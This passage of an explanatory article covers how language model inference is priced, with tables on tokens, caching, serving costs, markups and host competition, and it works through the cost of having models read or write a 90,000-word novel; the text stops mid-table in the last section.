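# The falling price of language model inference, compared with books and other ordinary goods

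## Tokens, models and price lists

A language model is a computer program that continues text that a user supplies, generating one small piece at a time. A company first trains the model, a long and expensive computation that ends before the model goes on sale. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer, and each request costs the company money. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest sellers, charge for inference by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, measured in tokens.

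The price of inference has fallen fast. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a price of $1 per million input tokens for Luna, its smallest model at the time, according to the record of model prices on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). By late September OpenAI charged $0.10 per million for the next Luna. At that rate, sending a model the text of a 75,000-word book costs about a cent, which invites comparison with the price of books and other ordinary goods.

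### What a token is

A token is a piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text up before it reaches the model. Take the sentence "The librarian catalogued unreadable manuscripts." A tokenizer might cut it like this:

The | librarian | catalog | ued | un | readable | manuscripts | .

That makes eight tokens for five words, since the full stop is also a token. Ordinary prose uses fewer tokens per word, because short, common words are usually single tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

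The rule is rough, and it may make newer models look cheaper than they are. Willison ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the tokenizers of two Anthropic models with the same regular list price, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5. The English text came to 2,356 tokens with the older tokenizer and 3,341 with the newer one, an increase of 42%. The token count rose by a third for the Spanish text and by about 1% for the Chinese. After a 42% increase, an English document that had averaged 0.75 words per token would average about 0.53, and a customer would pay 42% more to send it at the same list price.

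### What the provider charges for

The prices on these lists apply to the API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives the answer. Input is everything the software sends, including instructions, documents, the question and usually the conversation so far, which the software resends with every new question. Output is everything the model generates. On all the models in the table below, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, mainly because a model can process many prompt tokens at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

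Software sends so much of the same text repeatedly that providers offer a discount on cached input, which is text they have already processed and kept for a while. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the normal rate each time the software sends it again. Sending a document twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of double. The discount is larger on the most expensive models. On Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, compared with $8 for fresh input.

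The number of reasoning tokens is harder to foresee. Many current models generate working before the answer, and the provider bills it as output even if the user never sees it. Customers can usually control how much working the model does through a setting called "effort". Willison gives every new model the same one-line request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum effort, at the same price per token. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, spent $2,407 running Google's Gemini 4 Argon through its benchmark, according to a breakdown that Willison reproduces. Reasoning accounted for $815 of that and visible output for $313.

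To compare models with a single figure, analysts often use a blended price, an average of the input and output rates. The usual weights are three parts input to one part output:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

When output costs five times as much as input, a mix of three parts input to one part output comes to twice the input price. The weights are only a convention. AnotherWrapper's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* (2026) weights input and output equally, which gives $30 per million tokens for a model that charges $10 for input and $50 for output, while the three-to-one mix gives $20. One table's blended price can therefore be 50% higher than another's without either containing a mistake. Neither mix accounts for cached input.

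### Why one company sells several models

More capable models generally cost more to run, and much of customers' work does not need them. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a range of models, from a frontier model, which is one of the most capable on sale anywhere, down to a small model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the small tier as suited to cost-sensitive, high-volume work, and Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 5.5 for jobs such as summarizing, classifying and routing requests. A frontier model can also plan a job and hand the simple parts to a small one.

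Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5.2, now costs 80 times as much per token as its cheapest, Haiku 5.5. If a shop used a model to sort a million customer emails by subject, with 200 tokens in each email and five in each label, the job would cost $22.50 with Haiku and $1,800 with Fable, not counting reasoning tokens. Few shops would pay the difference for slightly better labels. Programmers face the same choice. Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, recalls that when the first Fable came out, "the cost was so high and Opus was good enough" for most code. Opus is Anthropic's next model down. Breunig says developers then began to think about which work to give to which model.

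List prices in US dollars per million tokens, for standard service and short prompts, as of November 2026:

| Model | Provider | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended (3:1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 16.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 16.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 8.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
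| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The figures for Astra and Sol come from the 21 November edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and those for Terra and Luna from the 6 November edition. OpenAI's *Compare models* still listed the Astra and Sol figures on 4 December. The Fable and Haiku prices are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and the Opus and Sonnet prices are in Anthropic's October price list.

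A list price is the public rate before discounts, and many customers pay more or less than that. Both companies halve the list price for batch work, where the customer agrees to wait, and double it for fast service. Anthropic states in its rate card that a promotional price is not a list price, which matters when tracking prices over time. Google, for example, launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 and announced in advance that both rates would double on 1 December 2026. Willison reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 cost $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output in August, but $0.10 and $0.20 for customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products.

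### Long prompts

Some rates rise once a prompt passes a certain length, and the higher rate applies to the whole request, not only the excess. For Haiku 5.5 the threshold is 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words by the usual rule. Above it Anthropic charges $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, five times the short-prompt rates. Adding one token to a 100,000-token prompt therefore raises the cost of sending it from one cent to five. For GPT-6 Luna the threshold is 272,000 tokens, above which OpenAI doubles the input rate to $0.20 and raises the output rate by half, to $0.75. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same threshold for the previous frontier model, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports it for the current one. Anthropic lists no such increase for Fable 5.2.

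So two models with the same listed price can differ in cost on a long document. A 150,000-token prompt costs 1.5 cents with Luna and 7.5 cents with Haiku, which adds a surcharge for long prompts. A customer can bring the Haiku cost back to 1.5 cents by splitting the document in two, provided that the question doesn't require seeing both halves at once.

### A small bill

Suppose someone sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 7,500-word report (10,000 tokens) and asks two questions about it, one after the other. Each answer is 300 words long (400 tokens) and follows 1,600 tokens of reasoning. The software stores the report in the cache at the first question, and OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for this instead of the usual $8.

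| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request: report, stored in cache | 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.1000 |
| Question | 50 | $8.00 | $0.0004 |
| Reasoning | 1,600 | $40.00 | $0.0640 |
| Answer | 400 | $40.00 | $0.0160 |
| Second request: report, from cache | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.0040 |
| First question and answer, plus new question | 500 | $8.00 | $0.0040 |
| Reasoning | 1,600 | $40.00 | $0.0640 |
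| Answer | 400 | $40.00 | $0.0160 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.2684** |

The exchange costs about 27 cents. Nearly half of that pays for reasoning, and the two answers the person reads cost little more than three cents. Without the cache, the total would be 32 cents. With GPT-6 Luna, the exchange would cost a third of a cent if the model used the same number of tokens.

Agents, which are models that work through a long job by calling software tools and rereading the results, use a very different mix of tokens from the one in the blended price. On the day Claude Fable 5 came out, Willison used it mostly for programming and published the token counts. At that model's rates, the 57.6 million tokens read from the cache cost $57.60, the 769,300 written to it $9.62, the 64,400 of uncached input $0.64 and the 300,900 of output $15.05, or about $83 in all. Without caching, the same day's use would have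 cost about $600. There were nearly 200 tokens of input for each token of output, compared with three in the blended price.

### Subscriptions and free services

Most chatbot users never receive bills like these. Under metered access, the customer pays for each token, with no limit on the total unless someone sets one. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for a usage allowance and pays nothing extra for each question within it. Anthropic sets weekly limits for its subscribers and also five-hour limits for most of them. How quickly they reach a limit depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Anthropic's Max plan allows five times as much use as its Pro plan.

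Whether a subscription is cheap therefore depends on how much a person uses it. In June 2026 Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 each a month and using about $1,000 worth of tokens from each, at API rates. A light user pays more for a subscription than the tokens would cost at those rates. Pro cost $20 a month in July, enough to buy about 75 exchanges like the one in the bill above, or several thousand of them with Luna. The plans also differ in which models they include. Pro subscribers can use Opus within their allowance but have to buy extra usage credits for Fable.

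The provider of a free service pays for inference, and the user accepts tighter limits and usually a less capable model. Anthropic's free plan includes Sonnet and Haiku but not Opus or Fable. Google gives free users Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in that family. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, however, the company put free users of two of its products on the mid-range Terra in July 2026. Most paying subscribers could choose between Terra and the cheaper Luna, but free users could not.

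### Three meanings of "the price"

Claims that AI has become cheaper or more expensive can refer to any of three prices. One is the price per token, which is listed for each model. Even if this price stays the same, a new tokenizer can raise the bill by splitting the same text into more tokens.

The price at constant capability is what a customer must pay to reach a fixed level of performance with any available model. It can fall even if no company changes the rate for an existing model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Terra in June 2026, it described the model as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. If that is right, the price of GPT-5.5's level of performance halved that day.

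The price per task is the total charge for a finished piece of work, including reasoning, repeated input and failed attempts. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on short prompts. Willison reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, with all three models at the same named effort setting, the average task cost about 10 cents with Luna, 12 cents with Ember and 25 cents with Haiku. Ember and Haiku scored almost the same, and Luna scored well below them.

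## How a provider sets the price of a token

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what it costs them to serve a token. Outsiders can estimate it, because cloud companies rent out the necessary chips at public rates and anyone can download an open-weight model and measure how fast it runs. The price also includes a markup, which depends on competition and on what customers will pay.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

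A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion of them. To process a token, a chip has to fetch the parameters from its memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each one. Either the fetching or the arithmetic takes longer, depending on the job.

Inference starts with the prompt. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can fetch a block of parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. The arithmetic then takes longer than the fetching, as the explainer *This is prefill* describes. The chip also stores some intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them.

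The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must load the parameters again, along with the stored results for all the text so far. According to a companion piece, *This is decode*, this stage consists mostly of loading data, so memory speed determines how fast the model generates tokens.

Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used to run language models, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At one byte per parameter, it takes 21 milliseconds to read Llama 3 70B and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A chip that served one user at a time would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

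Providers avoid most of this waste by batching, which means generating the next token for many customers' requests at once, so that they all share one fetch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the chip time that each output token takes up:

chip time per token = the larger of (time to fetch the parameters ÷ requests in the batch) and (arithmetic time per token)

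Applying it to Llama 3 70B, with Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour for the chip, gives these figures:

| Requests in the batch | Each user's wait between tokens | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21 ms | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 ms | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | $0.04 |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | $0.04 |

A bigger batch lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down, up to about 300 requests. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding requests only makes everyone wait longer. *Inference Arithmetic* puts the threshold at 295 tokens processed at once. A prompt of a few thousand tokens exceeds this on its own, so input is cheap to process even when demand is low.

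The table's four cents for output is too low for real servers because it leaves out the stored results, which take up memory, and the time that chips spend communicating when a model runs on several of them. Erdil's fuller calculation includes both and puts Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per parameter, at about $0.70 per million output tokens, compared with $0.11 if the chips did arithmetic at full speed all the time. Generating output therefore uses about 17% of their practical capacity for arithmetic. Erdil expects input to use at least 50%, which would make an input token about a third as expensive as an output token. OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o had the same three-to-one ratio.

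Erdil estimates that chips generally do arithmetic three to five times less efficiently on output than on input. The five-to-one price ratio on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models is at the top of that range. Other sellers' ratios vary more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. The median output price was three times the input price, and half of the ratios lay between two and five. Many models had roughly equal input and output prices, and more capable models tended to have larger gaps.

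### From chip hours to dollars per million tokens

Given the rent for a chip and a measurement of its output, the cost of a token follows from one line of arithmetic:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost ÷ tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all the requests in its batch. That is 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.42. If requests fill only 40% of the chip's capacity, it produces 2.88 million tokens an hour for the same $3, and the cost rises to about $1.04 per million.

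Three dollars an hour is a realistic round number for the cost of one chip. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) uses a rental price of $2.49 an hour for an H100 in March 2026. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that buying and running a server with eight newer Nvidia chips costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $2.85 per chip per hour.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) reaches a similar figure by adding up assumed costs, starting with $285,000 for an eight-chip server. With networking, storage, financing, maintenance and data center space, each chip costs about $1.70 an hour whether or not it is working. Nearly three quarters of that goes on buying and financing the equipment. Electricity adds about 20 cents at most. If the chip is busy 70% of the time, each busy hour costs about $2.40, compared with $1.90 at 90% use and $3.40 at 50%. These figures already include idle time, so dividing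 by the rate of use again would count it twice.

How busy the chip is can matter more than the rent. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on an H100 at $6.98 an hour and varied only the number of requests arriving each second. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, and the cost of reading the input is included in these figures:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
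|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 s |

Patil switched off caching and some other optimizations, so a well-run service should do better. But the 24-fold difference between the first row and the last comes entirely from demand.

This lets a large provider charge a markup. Its customers' requests arrive at different times and together keep the chips busy, while a company running its own model may have too few requests to do better than the first row. At one request a second, a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, cost Patil $15.25 per million output tokens on two chips. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its customers had no chips to manage.

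The table also shows how much speed adds to the cost of a token. A provider might promise that 99% of requests will receive their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at intervals of no more than 0.05 seconds. The highest load at which Llama met this standard in Patil's tests was 25 requests a second, and its tokens cost 18% more at that load than at full load. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, meeting the standard raised the cost per token by 13% to 91%.

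### Model size

A larger model costs more to serve because the chips must fetch more parameters and do more arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, Erdil estimates a cost of $0.27 per million output tokens for Llama 3 70B and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters. These estimates assume that a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in parallel, much as it would read a prompt. Providers can also reduce the cost by storing each parameter less precisely. Going from two bytes to one cuts Erdil's estimate for the 70B model nearly in half.

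Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that this cuts the computation per token 18-fold. The saving in dollars is smaller, because different requests in a batch need different parameters and the chips have to fetch them all. Erdil puts DeepSeek-V3 at $1.10 per million output tokens, four times the figure for Llama 3 70B, even though DeepSeek-V3 uses about half as many parameters for each token.

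Patil's measurements are also mixed. A Qwen model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters cost 12% less to run than the 8-billion-parameter Llama at one byte per parameter, but 17% more at two bytes. An outsider would therefore need to know a lot about a closed model's design, beyond its size, to estimate what it costs to serve.

### Cached input and long prompts

When software sends the same text again, the provider can reuse the results it stored the first time and skip most of the computation, so it can sell this cached input at a tenth of the normal rate or less. Stored results take up memory, so customers pay more to keep them longer. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026) records Anthropic's charges in September 2026 as $6.25 per million tokens for five minutes of storage and $10 for an hour.

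Five-minute storage costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, so the normal rate was $5, and an hour of storage cost twice that. With cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, a customer who used the document twice in the hour would pay 2.1 times the price of sending it once, slightly more than sending it twice without the cache. The cache would save money only from the third use onward.

Even with a cache, a long prompt makes the answer more expensive, because the chip has to reread the stored results for every token it generates. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, since each request has its own results. Erdil calculates it for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token prompt produces 36 gigabytes of results, and rereading them costs about $6.06 per million output tokens if the chip costs $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, so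 the same prompt would add about a dollar per million output tokens.

Providers therefore have a reason to charge more for long prompts, as Anthropic does for Haiku and OpenAI does for Luna. The cost rises gradually with prompt length, but their prices jump at a threshold, partly to keep the price list simple.

### The markup

Serving is only one of a developer's costs. It also has to pay for research, staff, free users and training. Training is a sunk cost, meaning that answering one more request doesn't add to it, but a company that never earns it back will struggle to train the next model. (A company can also sell below cost for a while to win customers.)

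Du compared training costs with API prices for 18 models and found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price. The figure dropped to 0.13% in a comparison that allowed for differences between sellers and covered only 12 models. The link may exist mainly because some companies both spend more on training and charge more.

The markup is easiest to estimate for open-weight models, since outsiders know their design. In 2024 the fastest host using Nvidia chips charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and $0.90 for Llama 3 70B. Erdil estimates that such prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. No comparable public estimate exists for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

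### One model at several prices

A seller that can charge more than its costs can also charge customers different prices for the same tokens, which economists call price discrimination. The half-price batch services described earlier are partly an example. Customers who agree to wait are cheaper to serve, because the provider can fill its batches completely. In Patil's six setups, dropping the promise of speed cut the cost by between 11% and 48%, less than the 50% discount. The provider saves more if it can do the work at night on chips that would otherwise be idle. The discount also attracts people who wouldn't pay full price, such as a researcher with a million old documents to sort, without lowering the price for a chatbot company whose users expect an immediate answer.

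Providers charge more for faster service. Willison reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells a version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price, though cached input costs the same on both. Faster answers require smaller batches or more chips per request, so part of the higher price covers higher costs. Customers also seem to value speed highly. Erdil could match the speeds that hosts offered in 2024 only by assuming that a token delivered twice as fast was worth eight times as much. This is a rough inference from one model of the market, but it may explain why hosts leave so much of their chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

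Large customers negotiate their own rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, notes that these contracts are mostly confidential and that discounts for committed spending can bring the real price below the list price. Public prices for the same model can also differ. Zhu found three prices for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch rate, a marketplace's record of the developer's price, and the rates that resellers charged.

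According to Willison, in October 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, began giving subscribers on their $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans API credits equal to their monthly fee. Someone who would have spent that much on the API anyway now gets the chatbot subscription for free.

Meta offers the steepest of these discounts, to customers who share their data. In August, those customers paid a blended price of about $0.13 per million tokens for Muse Spark 1.2 instead of $2.00, a discount of 94%. The computation is the same at either price, so Meta is in effect paying about $1.88 per million tokens for the data and any extra business the low price brings in. A law firm with confidential files would probably have to pay the full rate.

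### Competition between hosts

The developer of a closed model decides who can sell it. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model's parameters and host the model, if the license allows it. The number of companies offering inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly through new hosts for open models. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models with at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had a single seller.

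Cloud companies that resell a closed model nearly always charge the developer's price. In an average week, 1.8% of listings for closed models changed price, compared with 5.5% for open models. Weighted by use, the shares were 0.9% and 10.5%.

Hosts of the same open model often charge very different prices. Speed explains some of the difference. About 14% of hosts ran a model more than five times as fast as its slowest host, and faster hosts tended to charge more. A host can also save money by storing the model's parameters less precisely or accepting only shorter prompts, so two listings with the same name may not be quite the same product.

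Customers respond weakly to price differences between hosts, even though the hosts sell nearly identical goods. When one host's price was 1% lower, its use was about 1.1% higher. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host automatically unless the customer chooses one.

Price and use are even more weakly related across different models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison doesn't adjust for quality, and better models usually cost more, so it understates how much customers care about price. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model, their estimate of the response to price roughly doubled.

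### Similar models at different prices

Demirer and colleagues also compared input prices in December 2025 with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark results from Artificial Analysis. At almost any score, the most expensive model cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest. Among 152 models, the score alone explained 10% of the variation in the logarithm of price. The score explained 42% when combined with whether the model was open, whether it could reason before answering and how long a prompt it accepted.

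Whether a model was open or closed made the biggest difference to its price. An open model cost about 87% less than a closed one with the same score. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis give a figure of about 90% in a 2026 follow-up.

Some of the gap probably reflects higher costs rather than profit. An open model's host usually didn't pay to train it, and the closed model may be more expensive to run. Benchmarks may also not measure things that customers care about, such as reliability or privacy. Closed models still handled about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens that December.

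Habit may also keep prices high. In Demirer and colleagues' data on companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to June 2025, more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. Azure offered few popular models besides OpenAI's, though, so these companies had less choice than OpenRouter's customers. The evidence from OpenRouter is limited too, because it handles only about 1% of the world's spending on inference, according to MIT Sloan, and its customers are more willing than most to try open models.

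The price people pay also depends on the task. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers working on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) used models with an average input price of $1.40 per million tokens. The average was $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Translators used some of the least capable models, presumably because those were good enough.

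Large price gaps between open and closed models remained in 2026. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its parameters within two weeks. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53, at a fifth of Astra's price per token. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost only twice as much as Kimi, so the size of the open-model discount depends heavily on which closed model it is measured against.

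### Price tiers

Du's paper divides the market into three tiers by input price per million tokens: flagship models above $5, mid-range models from $0.50 to $5, and economy models below $0.50. On March 28, 2026, prices for the 318 models that Du collected from OpenRouter ranged from $0.01 to $150, with a median of $0.27, so most of the models were in the economy tier.

The prices of one company's models can differ by a factor of 200. Du argues that this is at least ten times the difference in cost, and that companies use cheap and expensive versions to separate customers by how much they are willing to pay. Airlines do much the same with economy and business class. The argument is plausible, but Du didn't measure serving costs. Erdil's estimates of these costs for five models from 2023 and 2024 differ by a factor of 17. This gives Du's argument some support, although the models come from different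 companies and none is very small.

Du also finds that prices halve every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the mid-range, with no clear trend among flagships. The rates come from 60 hand-collected prices, and the fitted curves explain 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in the three tiers. The definition of the tiers is a bigger problem, because a flagship that drops below $5 is no longer counted as one, which limits how far prices in that tier can fall. Du also applies the definition inconsistently, citing GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship in one place and as the start of the mid-range decline in another.

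The paper's best evidence of a large markup comes from reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024, and a few months later DeepSeek offered R1, an open-weight reasoning model, for $0.55. Du takes this as proof that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell it for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. R1's price suggests that reasoning tokens need not cost $15 per million. But the 27-fold difference doesn't measure OpenAI's markup, because o1 may have been a larger model that cost more to run, and DeepSeek may have accepted a loss.

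## What it costs to have a model read or write a book

A provider's markup is hard to estimate, but a customer can price a job without knowing it. The list price and a word count are enough:

cost = words × tokens per word × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

Take a 90,000-word book, about the length of an ordinary novel. At three quarters of a word per token, or 1.33 tokens per word, it comes to 120,000 tokens. Sending it to GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens costs 1.2 cents. Having Luna generate the same amount of new text, at $0.50 per million, costs six cents. The same sums for OpenAI's larger models give:

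| Model | Reading the book once | Writing a book of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.012 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.96 | $4.80 |

"Reading" here means sending the whole text as input once, at the standard rate and without a cache. "Writing" means generating 120,000 tokens from a short prompt, with no reasoning. In practice, a customer who sends a book would also pay for the model's response. A 500-word summary would add 2.7 cents on Astra and a thirtieth of a cent on Luna, plus the cost of any reasoning.

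The cost rises in proportion to the length of the book up to about 204,000 words, where Luna's higher price for long prompts begins. A 250,000-word novel is over that threshold, so it would cost 6.7 cents to read instead of 3.3.

### Tokenizers and hidden price changes

The table leaves out Anthropic's models because they now split the same book into more tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and kept the list price at $5 for input and $25 for output. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that the same text could become 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison (2026) tried one long English prompt and got 7,335 tokens instead of 5,039, or 1.46 times as many.

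Later Claude models use the new tokenizer too. Anthropic says the same text takes about 30% more tokens in Haiku 5.5 than in Haiku 4.5, which makes the book 156,000 tokens long. That is over Haiku's threshold of 100,000 tokens, so reading it costs 7.8 cents. With the old tokenizer it would have cost 6 cents at the same rate.

Thirty percent may be too low for English prose. In the test described earlier, from *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026), the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grew by 42% and a long file of Python code by only 27%. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) measured an increase of about 25% for one long prompt on that model and called it a hidden price increase. None of these documents is a novel, so the next table shows the cost of reading the book with both a 30% and a 42% increase.

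| Change of model | Input price per million | Older model | Newer model, 30% more tokens | Newer model, 42% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | $1.00 to $0.50 | 12.0¢ | 7.8¢ | 8.5¢ |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5.5 | $3.00 to $2.00 | 36.0¢ | 31.2¢ | 34.1¢ |
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | $5.00 to $4.00 | 60.0¢ | 62.4¢ | 68.2¢ |

Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than it did for Opus 4.6, yet the book costs more to read. The price of Sonnet fell by a third, but the cost of reading the book fell by only 5% to 13%. Haiku's advertised price fell by 90%, from $1 to $0.10, but the book is so long that it is charged at a higher rate, so reading it costs only about a third less. Splitting the book in two would reduce the cost to about 1.6 cents.

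Some of the extra charge may cover added computation, because the model has to process every token and the new tokenizer splits a text into more of them. Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, so customers might also get better answers for the money.

Actual bills seem to have risen less than the English test documents suggest. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts, for OpenRouter usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Most of that usage was programming, and token counts grew less for code than for English prose in Willison's tests. The increase is probably larger for someone who sends novels to a model.

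### PDFs and recordings

The costs so far are for plain text. A PDF of the same book can use far more tokens, probably because the model receives an image of each page as well as the words. Willison's 30-page, text-heavy PDF used 60,934 tokens on Opus 4.7, or about 2,000 per page. At that rate, a 300-page PDF of the book would use about 609,000 tokens and cost $4.87 to read with Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $1.25 for 156,000 tokens of plain text. The actual cost could be lower, since a page of a novel may contain fewer words than a page of Willison's document.

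Anthropic estimates in its price list that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper takes about 125,000 tokens. By that estimate, reading one paper could cost about as much as reading a novel in plain text.

An audiobook needs transcribing before a text model can read it. In September OpenAI estimated the cost of its cheapest transcription model at $0.003 a minute. At 150 words a minute, a 90,000-word audiobook lasts ten hours and would cost $1.80 to transcribe. Luna could then read the transcript for a little over a cent.

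### Asking twenty questions

A student writing an essay might ask Astra twenty questions about the book, one at a time. The software sends the book again with each question, so without a cache the input alone would cost 20 × $0.96 = $19.20. With a cache, storing the book at the first question costs $1.20 and reusing it for each of the other 19 costs 4.8 cents, for a total of $2.11.

This covers only the book. Suppose that each question is 50 tokens long, each answer is 400, and the model generates 1,600 reasoning tokens before each answer, as in the small bill earlier. The software also resends the earlier questions and answers each time, without caching them. The full bill is then:

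| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, stored in cache | 120,000 | $10.00 | $1.20 |
| Book, from cache 19 times | 2,280,000 | $0.40 | $0.91 |
| Questions and earlier conversation | 86,500 | $8.00 | $0.69 |
| Reasoning | 32,000 | $40.00 | $1.28 |
| Answers | 8,000 | $40.00 | $0.32 |
| **Total** | | | **$4.40** |

On Luna, the same twenty questions would cost about seven cents.

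If the student had all the questions ready at the start, sending them together would be cheaper. The software would send the book once, for 96 cents, and the total would be about $2.57 if the model generated the same amount of output. Asking one at a time makes sense when each question depends on the previous answer.

The $1.20 pays for 30 minutes of storage. OpenAI also sells 12-hour storage at $20 per million tokens, which would suit someone who asks questions over a day. The longer storage raises the cost of the book's input from $2.11 to $3.31.

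Fable 5.2 has the same list prices as Astra for fresh input and output. It would split the book into more tokens, but its cached input costs half as much, and the two differences nearly cancel out. At 156,000 tokens, the book's input for twenty questions would cost $2.15 with five-minute storage. A student who pauses for more than five minutes would need Anthropic's one-hour storage, which raises the cost to $3.09.

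### Writing the book

The $4.80 for having Astra write the book is a minimum, because it covers only a single attempt at 90,000 words, and the result may not be worth reading.

One answer from Astra can be up to 128,000 tokens long, so the book fits, with 8,000 tokens left for reasoning. The current Claude models have the same limit but use 30% more tokens per word, so one answer holds only about 74,000 words. Fable would need at least two answers to write the book, and the output would cost $6.24.

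A writer would more likely ask for one chapter at a time and send the earlier chapters along with each request, so that the plot stays consistent. Suppose the book has 20 chapters of 4,500 words, or 6,000 tokens each. By the last chapter, the software has sent 1.14 million tokens of earlier text. The cost on Astra would be:

| Item | Without cache | With cache |
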